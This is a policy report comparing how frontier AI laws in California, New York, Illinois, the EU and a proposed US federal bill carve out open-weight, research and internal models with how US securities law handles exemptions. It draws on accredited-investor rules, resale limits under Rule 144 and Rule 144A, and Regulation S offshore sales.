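# Designing and policing exemptions for open-weight, research and internal models in AI law: lessons from securities regulation

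## How securities law and frontier AI law make exceptions

Frontier AI laws put duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these duties involve disclosure, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting on each new model, and telling the government when something goes badly wrong. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law. The European Union has similar rules in its AI Act, and a bill in the US Congress would create a federal version. All of them make exceptions, which may apply because a company is too small, a model took too little computing power to train, a university is doing research, or a model is never released outside the company.

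Since 1933, US securities law has required anyone who wants to sell shares or bonds to the public to register first, by filing a disclosure document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), unless an exception applies. Sellers have spent nine decades stretching those exceptions while the SEC and the courts closed the gaps, so anyone drafting exemptions for AI can look to that record for lessons. Published studies of the AI statutes, such as *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Washington think tank CSIS, compare those laws with one another or with EU rules. This report goes further by comparing them with securities law, and it infers the parallels from the legal texts unless it names a source that draws them.

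### Registration as the default

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 requires every sale of securities to be registered by default. A company selling its own shares or bonds (the issuer) generally may not offer them until it has filed a registration statement, and may not complete a sale until the statement takes effect. The statement covers the company's business, managers, risks and audited accounts. SEC staff look at whether the disclosure is adequate and leave buyers to judge whether the investment is good.

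Section 5 has no minimum size, so on its own it would require an incorporated bakery to make a federal filing before selling a few shares to the owner's sister. Section 4 contains exemptions, and the SEC has added more by rule. Section 4(a)(1) exempts everyone except issuers, underwriters and dealers, so ordinary investors can sell their shares without registering them. For companies raising money, the important exemption is section 4(a)(2), which covers "transactions by an issuer not involving any public offering", though the Act does not define a public offering.

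In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court addressed when a stock offering counts as private and is therefore exempt from registration. The animal-feed company had sold nearly $2 million of unregistered stock to its own employees between 1947 and 1951, arguing that an offer to "key employees" was private. Those employees included a stenographer, a bakeshop foreman and a veterinarian. The Court ruled against the company, holding that the exemption depends on whether the people receiving the offer can fend for themselves, which it tied to their access to the kind of information that registration would produce. It also put the burden of proof on the company claiming the exemption.

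An issuer can rarely be sure in advance that a court will see its buyers as able to fend for themselves. The SEC therefore created safe harbors, sets of precise conditions that, if met, guarantee compliance with a vaguer legal test. The best known is Rule 506, part of Regulation D, which the SEC adopted in 1982. Regulation D also contains Rule 504, a separate exemption for small offerings. Regulation S covers sales abroad, and Rule 701 covers shares that private companies give their staff as pay. The six exemptions below are the most relevant to AI. Two of them refer to accredited investors, who qualify by wealth, income or professional credential.

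| Exemption | What it frees from registration | Condition it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4(a)(2) | An issuer's private sale | No public offering: the people approached can fend for themselves |
| Rule 504 | An issuer's sales of up to $10 million in 12 months | The size cap, and an issuer that does not already file regular reports with the SEC |
| Rule 506(b) | An issuer's private sale of any amount | No general advertising; any number of accredited investors, but at most 35 other buyers, who must be able to evaluate the investment, alone or with an adviser |
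| Rule 506(c) | An issuer's advertised sale of any amount | Every buyer is an accredited investor, and the issuer takes reasonable steps to verify it |
| Rule 144A | Resales by holders other than the issuer | The buyer is a large institution, in most cases one with at least $100 million invested in securities |
| Regulation S | Offers and sales outside the United States | The transaction takes place offshore, with no selling effort aimed at the US market |

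Securities sales that are exempt from registration remain fully subject to the federal ban on securities fraud. A company using Regulation D must also send the SEC a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. Under an anti-avoidance rule, the company cannot use Regulation D for a deal that meets every condition on paper but is part of a scheme to evade registration.

### Compute, weights, fine-tuning and distillation

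Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The US AI laws set their threshold at a cumulative total of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. CSIS expands the usual abbreviation, FLOPs, as operations per second, but that measures a chip's speed, not the total the laws use.

Training a model adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data, to give it a new skill or alter its behavior, sometimes including its refusals. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It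 does not require the stronger model's weights, and it can pass on some of that model's ability with far less compute than the original training took.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 was the first of the US statutes. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the 10^26-operation threshold. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

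Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is defined narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

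The smaller tier's transparency report can contain little more than a website, a contact route, the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarize their risk assessments in each transparency report. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

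The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's SB 53 word for word, with minor differences. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact people, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* also identifies an exemption for universities that California lacks.

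Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first in US law. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result.

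The EU AI Act covers more companies. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

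Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal proposal with four colleagues in July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts companies into three tiers, mainly by how much they spend on AI development. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers would also need a framework, an annual audit and registration with a new official in the Commerce Department. Very large developers would, in addition, have to retain a federally licensed verification organization to judge continually whether their risk reduction is adequate.

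The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office adds that the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in these areas, and that the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Key dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Duties apply from August 2, 2025; the Act as adopted lets the Commission enforce them from August 2, 2026 |
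| California SB 53 | In force | Governor signed September 29, 2025; effective January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect | Governor signed December 2025; effective January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in effect | Governor signed July 7, 2026; disclosure statements from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | Introduced July 23, 2026 |

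By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, had recorded only the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, with control passing in January 2027. On December 1, Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that voters had backed AI guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them, which suggests that her own bill had not passed. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

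Apart from these laws, a June 2026 executive order set up a testing framework under which developers may give the federal government access to models before release. CSIS describes the framework as voluntary, so a company that doesn't take part needs no exemption.

### Exemptions and scope limits

People use "exemption" loosely for two different legal devices in all these laws. An exemption in the strict sense frees someone from a duty that would otherwise apply, usually on conditions. A scope limit is a definition or threshold that keeps someone outside the duty from the start, so they have no exemption to qualify for or lose.

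SB 53's definition of "deploy" is an example of the second device. A developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use the model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Suppose a company trains a model with twice the threshold compute and uses it only to write the company's own code. The company is a frontier developer, since that status begins with training. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins only with deployment and no third party has the model. It doesn't need to file anything or meet any conditions to stay outside the duty, and there is no time limit. If its group has more than $500 million in revenue, the requirements for a framework and summaries on internal use still apply. Below that figure, only incident reporting and the ban on false statements apply.

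An issuer selling shares privately under Rule 506(b) is subject to the duty to register, and the sale is illegal unless the exemption holds. The issuer has to avoid general advertising, keep to the limit on non-accredited buyers and file Form D, and if anyone challenges the sale, it has to prove that it qualified. Under SB 53, by contrast, a state attorney general suing over a missing transparency report would presumably have to show that the company had deployed the model.

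The $500 million revenue line and the compute line work in the same way. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, gives an example of how much such definitions matter. The FRONTIER Act's forerunner, a discussion draft from June 2026, required a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. The July bill moved that floor from the bottom tier to the definition of a large developer, which brought low-revenue laboratories under the basic transparency duties.

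The contrast is imperfect, because securities law also has scope limits, most importantly the definition of a security, and SB 53 has a few true conditional exceptions. A developer may redact trade secrets from its published documents if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those secrets allow and keeps the full version for five years. If the Office of Emergency Services designates an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, a developer may follow that standard instead, but it must first tell the state that it intends to, and a breach of the federal standard then becomes a breach of SB 53. This is quite similar to an SEC exemption that requires a notice filing. However, these exceptions only govern how a covered company discloses and do not affect which companies are covered.

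It is reasonable to prefer scope limits because they are easy to apply and a company can usually tell whether it is covered. SB 53 aims for this clarity by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can determine their status before training begins and whether outsiders can verify it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors similarly defend its scope limit as a way to spare small firms. In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to large development spending would keep the bill focused on a handful of companies and away from startups.

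The drawback of a scope limit is that the regulator learns nothing about whoever falls outside the definition. The SEC learns of private offerings through Form D. California receives no comparable notice when a company trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house, unless the company is large enough that it must submit the summaries on internal use. California's legislature recognized part of the problem when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation might then be necessary. A regulator can tighten or withdraw a conditional exemption in the meantime, but changing a scope limit requires changing the definition, which in California means going back to the legislature.

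### The three carve-outs

Three gaps in the AI laws matter most for the comparison with securities exemptions: open weights, research and internal deployment.

Only European law has a true exemption for open weights. A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license, with the weights, architecture and usage information public, does not have to keep technical documentation or inform firms building on the model, unless the model presents systemic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no similar exemption. Posting weights online lets third parties copy and modify the model, which is deployment on any reading. The US House of Representatives bill also lists the release of weights among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification" of a model and so trigger a new transparency report. An open-weight developer in the United States therefore falls outside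 these laws mainly by being below the compute or revenue thresholds.

The laws vary more in how they treat research. The New York State Senate text exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they engage in academic research on AI models, and exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, without that limit. The university exemption requires no filing and does not restrict what happens to the model afterwards. California has no university exemption, but in both states the second sentence of the definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That sentence does not limit the number of testers or how long they keep access. The EU Act excludes models that exist solely for scientific research and development.

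Internal deployment means use of a model inside the organization that built it, without offering it to outsiders. Whether a duty applies to such use depends on the verb in the duty. New York's transparency report, like California's, is due only on deployment. But New York also requires a disclosure statement from any large developer before it can "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, so keeping the model in-house does not avoid that requirement. The federal bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and according to Lori Trahan's office, that power would extend to development and internal use.

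## Who may buy unregistered securities: the accredited investor test

Ralston Purina argued in its defense that the employees who bought its unregistered stock were "key" people. The details in Justice Clark's opinion for the Supreme Court make that hard to believe. Out of about 7,000 employees, 243 bought stock in 1947, 414 in 1949 and 411 in 1950. They lived in more than fifty widely separated communities, and the lowest salary among the 1950 buyers was $2,435. At trial the company explained that a key employee didn't need to hold any particular position, and could be someone ambitious and "sympathetic to management" whom it expected to promote. It had kept no record of who received the offers.

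Both lower courts had nevertheless ruled for the company, accepting that it had a sensible reason for choosing these people, which was to give its workforce a stake in the business. Clark replied that the reason was irrelevant, because electricians at a feed company are as much members of the investing public as their neighbors are. Top executives might be different, because their jobs can give them the kind of information a registration statement would contain. The SEC wanted the Court to add that an offer to a substantial number of people could never be private. Clark declined because the statute set no number, but he left the agency free to use one when deciding which cases to investigate.

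This standard was hard for an issuer's lawyer to plan around. It covered everyone who received an offer, including people who never bought. The issuer had to prove what information those people had access to, quite possibly years later and against a buyer whose investment had gone bad. The Court didn't say how much access was enough or how to establish it in advance. Two courts had just applied the test they thought was right to Ralston Purina's facts and reached the wrong answer, so a company had little reason to feel safe relying on its own lawyer's opinion. A mistake was also expensive, because buyers in an illegal unregistered sale can demand their money back.

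### Numbers in place of a judgment

Regulation D offered a way around most of this in 1982. Under its definition of an accredited investor, a person with a net worth above $1 million, or an income above $200,000 a year, could buy in a private offering without anyone checking what they knew about the company or investing. Posner (2015), who writes on securities rules for the law firm Cooley, quotes the SEC as saying that the definition is meant to identify, with a bright line, people whose "financial sophistication and ability to sustain the risk of loss" make registration unnecessary.

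This differs somewhat from the Supreme Court's test, in which Clark asked whether buyers had access to information. Rule 506 doesn't require an issuer to give accredited buyers any particular information. It is based on the assumption that a wealthy buyer can ask for what is missing or hire someone who knows what to ask, and can survive the loss if that fails.

*Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025), a study by SEC economists and a survey analyst, sets out the main current conditions. The $1 million in net worth may be joint with a spouse and excludes the main home. Income must have exceeded $200,000, or $300,000 for a couple, in each of the previous two years, with a reasonable expectation of the same in the current year. People also qualify if they hold certain professional licenses or are directors or executive officers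 of the issuer. The latter route follows the Court's own example of executives quite closely. A buyer also counts as accredited if the issuer reasonably believes that the buyer fits one of the categories, even if that belief is mistaken.

Any fixed test of this kind misclassifies some people. Someone who inherited $2 million last month and has never read a balance sheet is accredited, while a finance lecturer who earns $150,000 and has saved $600,000 is not, unless she holds one of the listed licenses. The SEC accepted such errors in exchange for a test that a company can apply before it sells anything. An issuer that falls outside the safe harbor can still fall back on the more flexible standard of section 4(a)(2) by arguing that its buyers could fend for themselves.

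The same test also applies to very different deals. According to SEC staff figures summarized on the Cooley PubCo blog (2023), issuers raised $19.8 trillion under Regulation D between 2009 and 2022. Operating companies made about two-thirds of the offerings but raised only 14% of the money, and private investment funds raised the rest. An SEC commissioner argued in a speech posted on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that when one exemption covers offerings of every size, its conditions will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

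### Forty years without indexing

The SEC has never adjusted the $1 million and $200,000 thresholds for inflation. In a 2023 review, SEC staff estimated that 1.51 million US households (1.8%) met the financial tests in 1983 and 24.3 million (18.5%) met them in 2022. The staff expect about 30% of households to qualify by 2032 if the thresholds don't change.

Those percentages come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a Federal Reserve survey that was not designed for this purpose. It records household income and assets, but the legal test applies to people. As Carman and colleagues point out, a household of four people earning $75,000 each has an income of $300,000 and can look accredited even though nobody in it is. The survey also records only one year's income, while the rule covers three. The staff review described its household count as a proxy.

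Carman and colleagues instead surveyed 6,392 adults in January 2024 and estimated that 12.6% of individuals qualify, most of them through net worth. But people asked for their net worth in one go may forget some of their assets. The two figures measure different things, and the true share of adults may well lie between them. These problems are too small to account for all of the growth since 1983.

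ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Pool of Accredited Investors Keeps Growing* (2023) reports the staff's calculation that, to keep pace with inflation, the income threshold would have had to reach $607,568 by 2022 and the net worth threshold $3,037,840. If prices have risen by about 3% a year since then, the equivalents in late 2026 are roughly $680,000 and $3.4 million. An income of $200,000 today would then buy about as much as a little under $60,000 did in 1982.

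Inflation accounts for most of the growth. The staff estimate that if the thresholds had been indexed to inflation, 8.5 million households would have qualified in 2022, about 6.5% of the total. Indexing would therefore have removed roughly two-thirds of the qualifying households, but the share would still have more than tripled since 1983. Real incomes and wealth grew over those four decades, and the staff also point to retirement saving. Employers used to promise a pension and manage the investments, whereas many workers now hold a retirement account in their own name, which counts toward their net worth. Some of these people are accredited because they saved steadily for thirty years, but have little investing experience and no adviser.

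No official ever decided that close to a fifth of households should qualify, though the SEC has had chances to reconsider the thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires it to review the definition every four years, and the SEC (2023) counts its latest staff report as the third such review, after those of 2015 and 2019. The Act does not require any change, and the thresholds stayed the same after all three reviews. While preparing its 2020 amendments, the SEC asked whether to make a one-time inflation adjustment, received mixed comments and left the thresholds unchanged. An article on that proposal in the National Law Review supported keeping them, on the ground that higher thresholds would disrupt the industry. In 2022 the SEC's small business advisory committee recommended keeping the current figures and considering indexing only from then on.

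That resistance is understandable, because restoring the 1982 values in 2022 would have taken accredited status away from nearly 16 million households, and customers away from the funds and startups that sell to them. If the SEC had indexed the thresholds in 1982, nobody would have lost anything they already had. This is an argument for deciding, when a rule is first written, how its thresholds will be adjusted. It applies to any unindexed threshold, including the revenue thresholds in the AI laws. The adjustment need not always follow consumer prices. If the aim had been to keep the accredited group at about 2% of households, even full indexing to consumer prices would have missed it by a wide margin.

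Congress tightened the test once, in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which excluded the value of an investor's main home from the $1 million net worth calculation. The SEC amended its rule to match in 2011. Before the Act, a retired couple with a paid-off $900,000 house and $200,000 in savings were accredited, even though they would have had to sell or borrow against the house to cover a serious loss.

The 2020 amendments gave individuals a way to qualify regardless of wealth. Holders of any of three securities licenses became accredited: the Series 7 for brokers, the Series 65 for investment advisers and the Series 82 for people who sell private offerings. The amendments also let the SEC add credentials by order, without rewriting the definition. Few people qualify this way. In the survey by Carman and colleagues, 1.7% of respondents said they held one of the licenses. That share is probably too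 high, because it implies more than four million adults, while the industry's own count at the end of 2023 was about 628,000 registered representatives and 401,000 investment adviser representatives, some of whom may be the same people.

### Checking the buyers

The two main versions of Rule 506 differ in how issuers check that buyers are accredited. Under Rule 506(b), which bars the issuer from advertising, buyers commonly certify themselves by ticking a box for income or net worth on a questionnaire and signing it. The issuer can rely on their answers if it reasonably believes them, which in practice means that it knows of nothing that contradicts them.

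The SEC added Rule 506(c) in 2013, after Congress told it to allow advertising in private offerings. The rule requires issuers that advertise to take "reasonable steps to verify" that buyers are accredited. An issuer can do this by checking the buyer's tax forms, by checking bank and brokerage statements together with a credit report, or by getting written confirmation from the buyer's lawyer, accountant or broker.

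Most issuers prefer Rule 506(b), the version without verification. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce said, in remarks republished by the financial markets news service Mondo Visione, that issuers were raising around $169 billion a year under Rule 506(c), compared with $2.7 trillion under Rule 506(b). The ratio is about the same in the narrower group of private company offerings open to retail investors. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, more than 17,000 such offerings raised $259 billion under 506(b) in the year to June 2023, while about 2,200 raised $16 billion under 506(c).

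Peirce, citing research by Sabrina Howell, attributed part of this to the cost and legal risk of verification. Investors may also dislike giving their tax returns to a company they hardly know. But verification can't be the whole explanation, because a venture fund that raises money from the same pension plans and wealthy families every few years has no use for advertising and would probably choose 506(b) even if verification cost nothing.

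The SEC's staff have since made verification much easier. In a March 2025 letter, they agreed that an issuer could treat a minimum investment of at least $200,000 for an individual, or $1 million for a legal entity, as evidence that the buyer is accredited. The buyer must also state in writing that it is accredited and that no third party has financed the minimum investment for this purpose, and the issuer must not know of anything that suggests otherwise. In February 2026, Commissioner Uyeda (2026) pointed to further guidance that lets an issuer use different methods to verify different buyers in the same offering.

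The minimum investment is fairly good evidence of wealth, because few people without a million dollars can put $200,000 of their own money into a single deal. It fits less well with the test's other purpose, because an investor whose net worth is just over $1 million would be committing about a fifth of it to one company, in securities that are hard to resell. A larger investment is stronger evidence that the buyer is accredited, but it also exposes the buyer to a larger loss.

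It is hard to establish how well self-certification keeps unqualified people out, and the two available sources disagree. According to the 2023 staff review, about 9.6 million investors took part in Regulation D offerings that began between 2009 and 2022, and 99.7% of them were accredited. About 27,900 were not, far fewer than Rule 506(b) permits. Issuers have a reason to avoid non-accredited investors, since selling to even one brings detailed disclosure requirements. But these numbers come from Form D, which issuers fill in themselves, and in a 506(b) offering their answers may be based only on the boxes that investors ticked.

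In the survey by Carman and colleagues, 4.3% of accredited investors and 1.1% of other investors reported owning private-market securities. The second group is about five times as large, so these percentages imply that at least half of the owners were not accredited. The estimate is uncertain because only about 80 respondents reported owning such securities and the question did not match the legal definitions. Some owners may have met the test when they bought and dropped below it later, and others may have misunderstood the question. Still, half is far more than 0.3%, and the SEC has no routine check that would show which is closer to the truth.

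### Entry by examination

On September 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on new ways to qualify that don't depend on money. One is an exam that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, would develop. The others are existing credentials, such as those of certified public accountants, chartered financial analysts and certified financial planners. The SEC sought comment under its 2020 power to add credentials by order, and none of these options is in force. *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026) describes a two-hour exam of roughly 75 multiple-choice questions, costing about $100. Anyone aged 18 or older could take it, and a pass would last ten years.

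Congress has been moving the same way. In July 2025 the House passed the Equal Opportunity for All Investors Act, which would direct the SEC to set up an exam. A year later, Almazora (2026) reported in *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients* on a House bill that would instead let people qualify by receiving professional advice from an investment adviser or broker. The adviser would supply the judgment that the investor may lack. But advisers who earn more from private products would then have a financial interest in their clients being accredited, a conflict that an exam avoids.

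Supporters of these changes argue that wealth is a bad measure of skill and that the rule keeps ordinary people out of good investments. Cooley PubCo reports that many commenters made these arguments to the SEC, and that some also said dollar thresholds disadvantage people in low-wage regions and groups that have suffered discrimination. Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of the brokerage app Robinhood, argued for an exam in the *Wall Street Journal* on November 30. In *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam*, Alois (2026) welcomed the article and called the present rule "broken and discriminatory". Robinhood would gain from a larger pool of eligible buyers, which is a reason to examine Tenev's argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

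Opponents think the skill argument misses half of the test's purpose. A well-informed investor can still lose everything in a startup that fails, and then be unable to pay the rent. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, wrote to the SEC in 2020 that buyers must be financially able to withstand a bad outcome as well as understand the risk. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, called the thresholds "feeble", according to Financial Advisor magazine, and asked the SEC to raise them significantly, index them, and leave out farm and retirement assets.

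### What wealth measures

The survey by Carman and colleagues allows a partial check on both positions, because it tested people's financial knowledge and asked about their experience.

| Measure | Accredited investors | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund knowledge (correct answers out of 11) | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Financial literacy (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Numeracy (out of 3) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
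| Uses a professional for investment decisions | 45.3% | 19.0% |
| Has at some time invested on a promise of a high or guaranteed return | 16.6% | 10.1% |

Accredited investors know more on average, so wealth is a signal of skill, but a noisy one. Scores vary so widely within each group that a randomly chosen non-accredited investor would beat a randomly chosen accredited one on the mutual fund questions roughly three times in ten. The two groups are nearly indistinguishable in numeracy. The average accredited investor got only a little over half of the mutual fund questions right, and mutual funds are much simpler than the terms of a private offering.

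The last row is the closest thing to evidence on fraud, and it counts against the idea that wealthy investors can look after themselves. Because people are reluctant to admit to being defrauded, the researchers avoided the word "fraud" and asked whether anyone had ever convinced them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return. Some of those who said yes may have had in mind a product as safe as a bank certificate of deposit. Accredited investors are also older, with 45% of them aged 60 or over, so they have had more years to meet a fraudster, and they have more money to attract one. The comparison doesn't adjust for either difference. It can't establish that wealth makes people easier to deceive, but it gives no sign that accredited status protects them.

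There is even less direct evidence on losses. Form D records how much an issuer raises but not how much its investors get back, so the SEC can't use it to compare how accredited and other buyers fare. After four decades, the SEC still can't tell whether its central test for private offerings picks out the right people. Its staff acknowledged in 2023 that they had little information on how sophisticated accredited investors are, what issuers tell them, or whether richer buyers can bargain for more disclosure.

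The survey suggests that accredited investors are less able to bear losses than the $1 million figure implies. When Carman and colleagues left retirement accounts out of net worth, the share of people who qualified fell from 12.6% to 9.4%. About a quarter of accredited investors therefore qualify only because of money they are likely to need in old age.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee would prefer that the SEC leave the rules on direct access unchanged and open private markets to ordinary people through registered funds. If policymakers do widen direct access, AltsWire reports, the committee wants them to rely on credentials or an exam and to consider capping less wealthy investors at a share of their income or net worth, such as 10%. The exam would test understanding, and the cap would limit losses. Financial Planning's *SEC advisory panel resists push to update investor criteria*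 reports that Andrea Seidt, a committee member and Ohio's securities commissioner, objected to the present choice between unlimited access and none, but also opposed moving unsophisticated investors straight from no access to unlimited access.

A cap would bring back the verification problem, because someone would have to add up an investor's purchases across unrelated issuers. An exam has to be hard enough to show that a buyer understands the risks. NASAA wants it to cover the risks of private markets, including how much less the buyer knows than the seller, and wants candidates to have practical experience. It has told Congress that the industry's existing entry-level exam would be inadequate. Passing even a good exam would give a buyer no more right to see the company's accounts than Ralston Purina's stenographer had, so Clark's original question would remain open.

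## Limits on resale, and how private offerings reached the public

Screening buyers does little good if those who pass can immediately resell to people who would not. Suppose a company sells $50 million of unregistered stock to one very rich investor on Monday, meeting every condition of Rule 506(b), and on Tuesday the investor sells it in small lots to 5,000 retirees. Monday's sale looks private. Section 4(a)(1), which lets ordinary investors resell without registering, seems to cover Tuesday's sales because the investor is neither the issuer nor a dealer. Yet the stock is now owned by 5,000 members of the public who have never seen a registration statement. The same problem arises with anything a recipient can pass on, including a model's weights.

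### Underwriters and restricted securities

Congress anticipated this in section 2(a)(11) of the Securities Act, which defines an underwriter. In everyday finance, an underwriter is an investment bank that buys a new issue and resells it. The legal definition also covers "any person who has purchased from an issuer with a view to" distributing the securities, so a dentist or a pension fund can be an underwriter. Section 4(a)(1) does not exempt underwriters, which makes Tuesday's sales illegal. The company also faces liability if it knew of the plan or made no effort to find out, because its own sale was then the first step of a public offering. Courts ask where the securities "come to rest". If they come to rest with the public, the offering was public, no matter how many private buyers held them first.

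The phrase "with a view to" is hard to apply because it describes a buyer's state of mind on the day of purchase. An investor who sells after three weeks may have planned to all along, or may have lost her job. The SEC's *Revisions to Rules 144 and 145* (2007) notes that the Act gives no specific criteria for telling these cases apart. In 1972 the SEC adopted Rule 144, a safe harbor that uses time as a stand-in for intention, much as Regulation D later used wealth as a stand-in for sophistication. An investor who has held the securities for long enough, and meets any other conditions that apply, is not an underwriter. The reasoning is that someone who has carried the risk of loss for many months probably did not buy as a conduit.

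The holding period applies to restricted securities, which are securities issued under a private exemption. The SEC listed the main kinds in 1995, including securities bought directly from the issuer in a private sale, most Regulation D securities, and shares that employees receive under Rule 701. A security stays restricted when one private holder sells it to another, though the new holder can often count the previous holder's time toward the holding period.

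Issuers must help enforce the limits on resale. Under Regulation D, a company must take reasonable care that its buyers are not underwriters. It can do so by asking whether they are buying for themselves, telling them in writing that they cannot freely resell, and printing a notice, called a legend, on the certificate. The legend warns the next buyer and alerts the transfer agent, the firm that keeps the company's list of owners. The agent will normally refuse to record a sale until someone shows that an exemption covers it, a check that works even when the seller is dishonest. Once a holder has met Rule 144's conditions, the issuer may remove the legend, but the SEC leaves disputes about removal to state law and private contracts.

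The SEC has shortened the holding period twice. The table gives the rules for outside investors, meaning those who neither control the company nor share a controller with it.

| Version of Rule 144 | Company that files regular reports with the SEC | Company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1997 changes | Limited resales after two years, free resale after three | The same |
| After the 1997 changes | Limited resales after one year, free resale after two | The same |
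| From February 15, 2008 | Resale after six months if the company's public information is current, free resale after one year | Free resale after one year |

"Limited" resales came with caps on volume, rules on how the securities were sold and, for larger amounts, a notice to the SEC on Form 144. Controlling shareholders and other affiliates still face those limits after the holding period ends. The SEC kept the limits because it believed most abuse in unregistered securities involved affiliates or shell companies, which have little or no business.

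### A closed market for institutions

An insurance company that holds $300 million of unregistered bonds may need to sell some this week rather than wait. In April 1990 the SEC adopted Rule 144A, which lets holders other than the issuer resell immediately, provided they sell only to large institutions known as qualified institutional buyers. An investment bank can buy a whole bond issue from a company in a private sale and resell it the same day to dozens of funds. Under a change set out in the SEC's *Eliminating the Prohibition Against General Solicitation and General Advertising in Rule 506*, the seller may now advertise the securities to anyone, but it must reasonably believe that every buyer qualifies.

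The securities remain restricted in the new owner's hands. An institution can sell them to another institution, sell them abroad or wait out the Rule 144 period, but it can't immediately sell them to the public. Rule 144A also excludes securities of the same class as any already listed on a US exchange, because identical public and private shares would be easy to mix up. If the issuer does not publish reports, holders and prospective buyers must in most cases have a right to obtain basic financial information from it. This partly addresses the Supreme Court's concern in *Ralston Purina* about what buyers could find out.

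### Offshore for forty days

The SEC adopted Regulation S in the same month as Rule 144A. It saw little reason to apply American registration rules to shares sold in other countries, where local law could protect the buyers. A US company could therefore sell abroad to any number of people, however inexperienced, without registering the shares.

When a US company that already filed reports with the SEC sold shares offshore under Regulation S, the main safeguard against their immediate resale in the United States was a 40-day restricted period. During that period, the company and its distributors could not sell the shares to Americans. But Regulation S did not classify the shares as restricted securities, so an offshore buyer could plan to sell them in New York on day 41, while someone who bought the same company's stock in an American private placement had to wait at least two years.

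The price difference made this attractive. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10 in the United States, and it sells a million of them to an offshore fund at $7.80. SEC economists later found that this discount, 22%, was about average for such deals. The fund immediately sells short, borrowing a million ordinary shares from a US broker and selling them at $10. After 40 days it returns the borrowed shares with the ones it bought offshore. The fund has made $2.2 million, less costs, and a fall in the share price could not have hurt it. American buyers have in effect paid for a new issue of stock without receiving a registration statement.

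The SEC (1995) described several other versions in an interpretive release that June. Some issuers sold to offshore shell companies that they or their associates had set up, which held the shares for 40 days and then sold them in the United States. In other cases the offshore buyer paid with a promissory note, often backed only by the shares, and repaid it by reselling the shares in the United States, so the money came from the American public. Owners of restricted stock also tried to "wash off" the restriction by selling the stock abroad and buying unrestricted shares of the same company.

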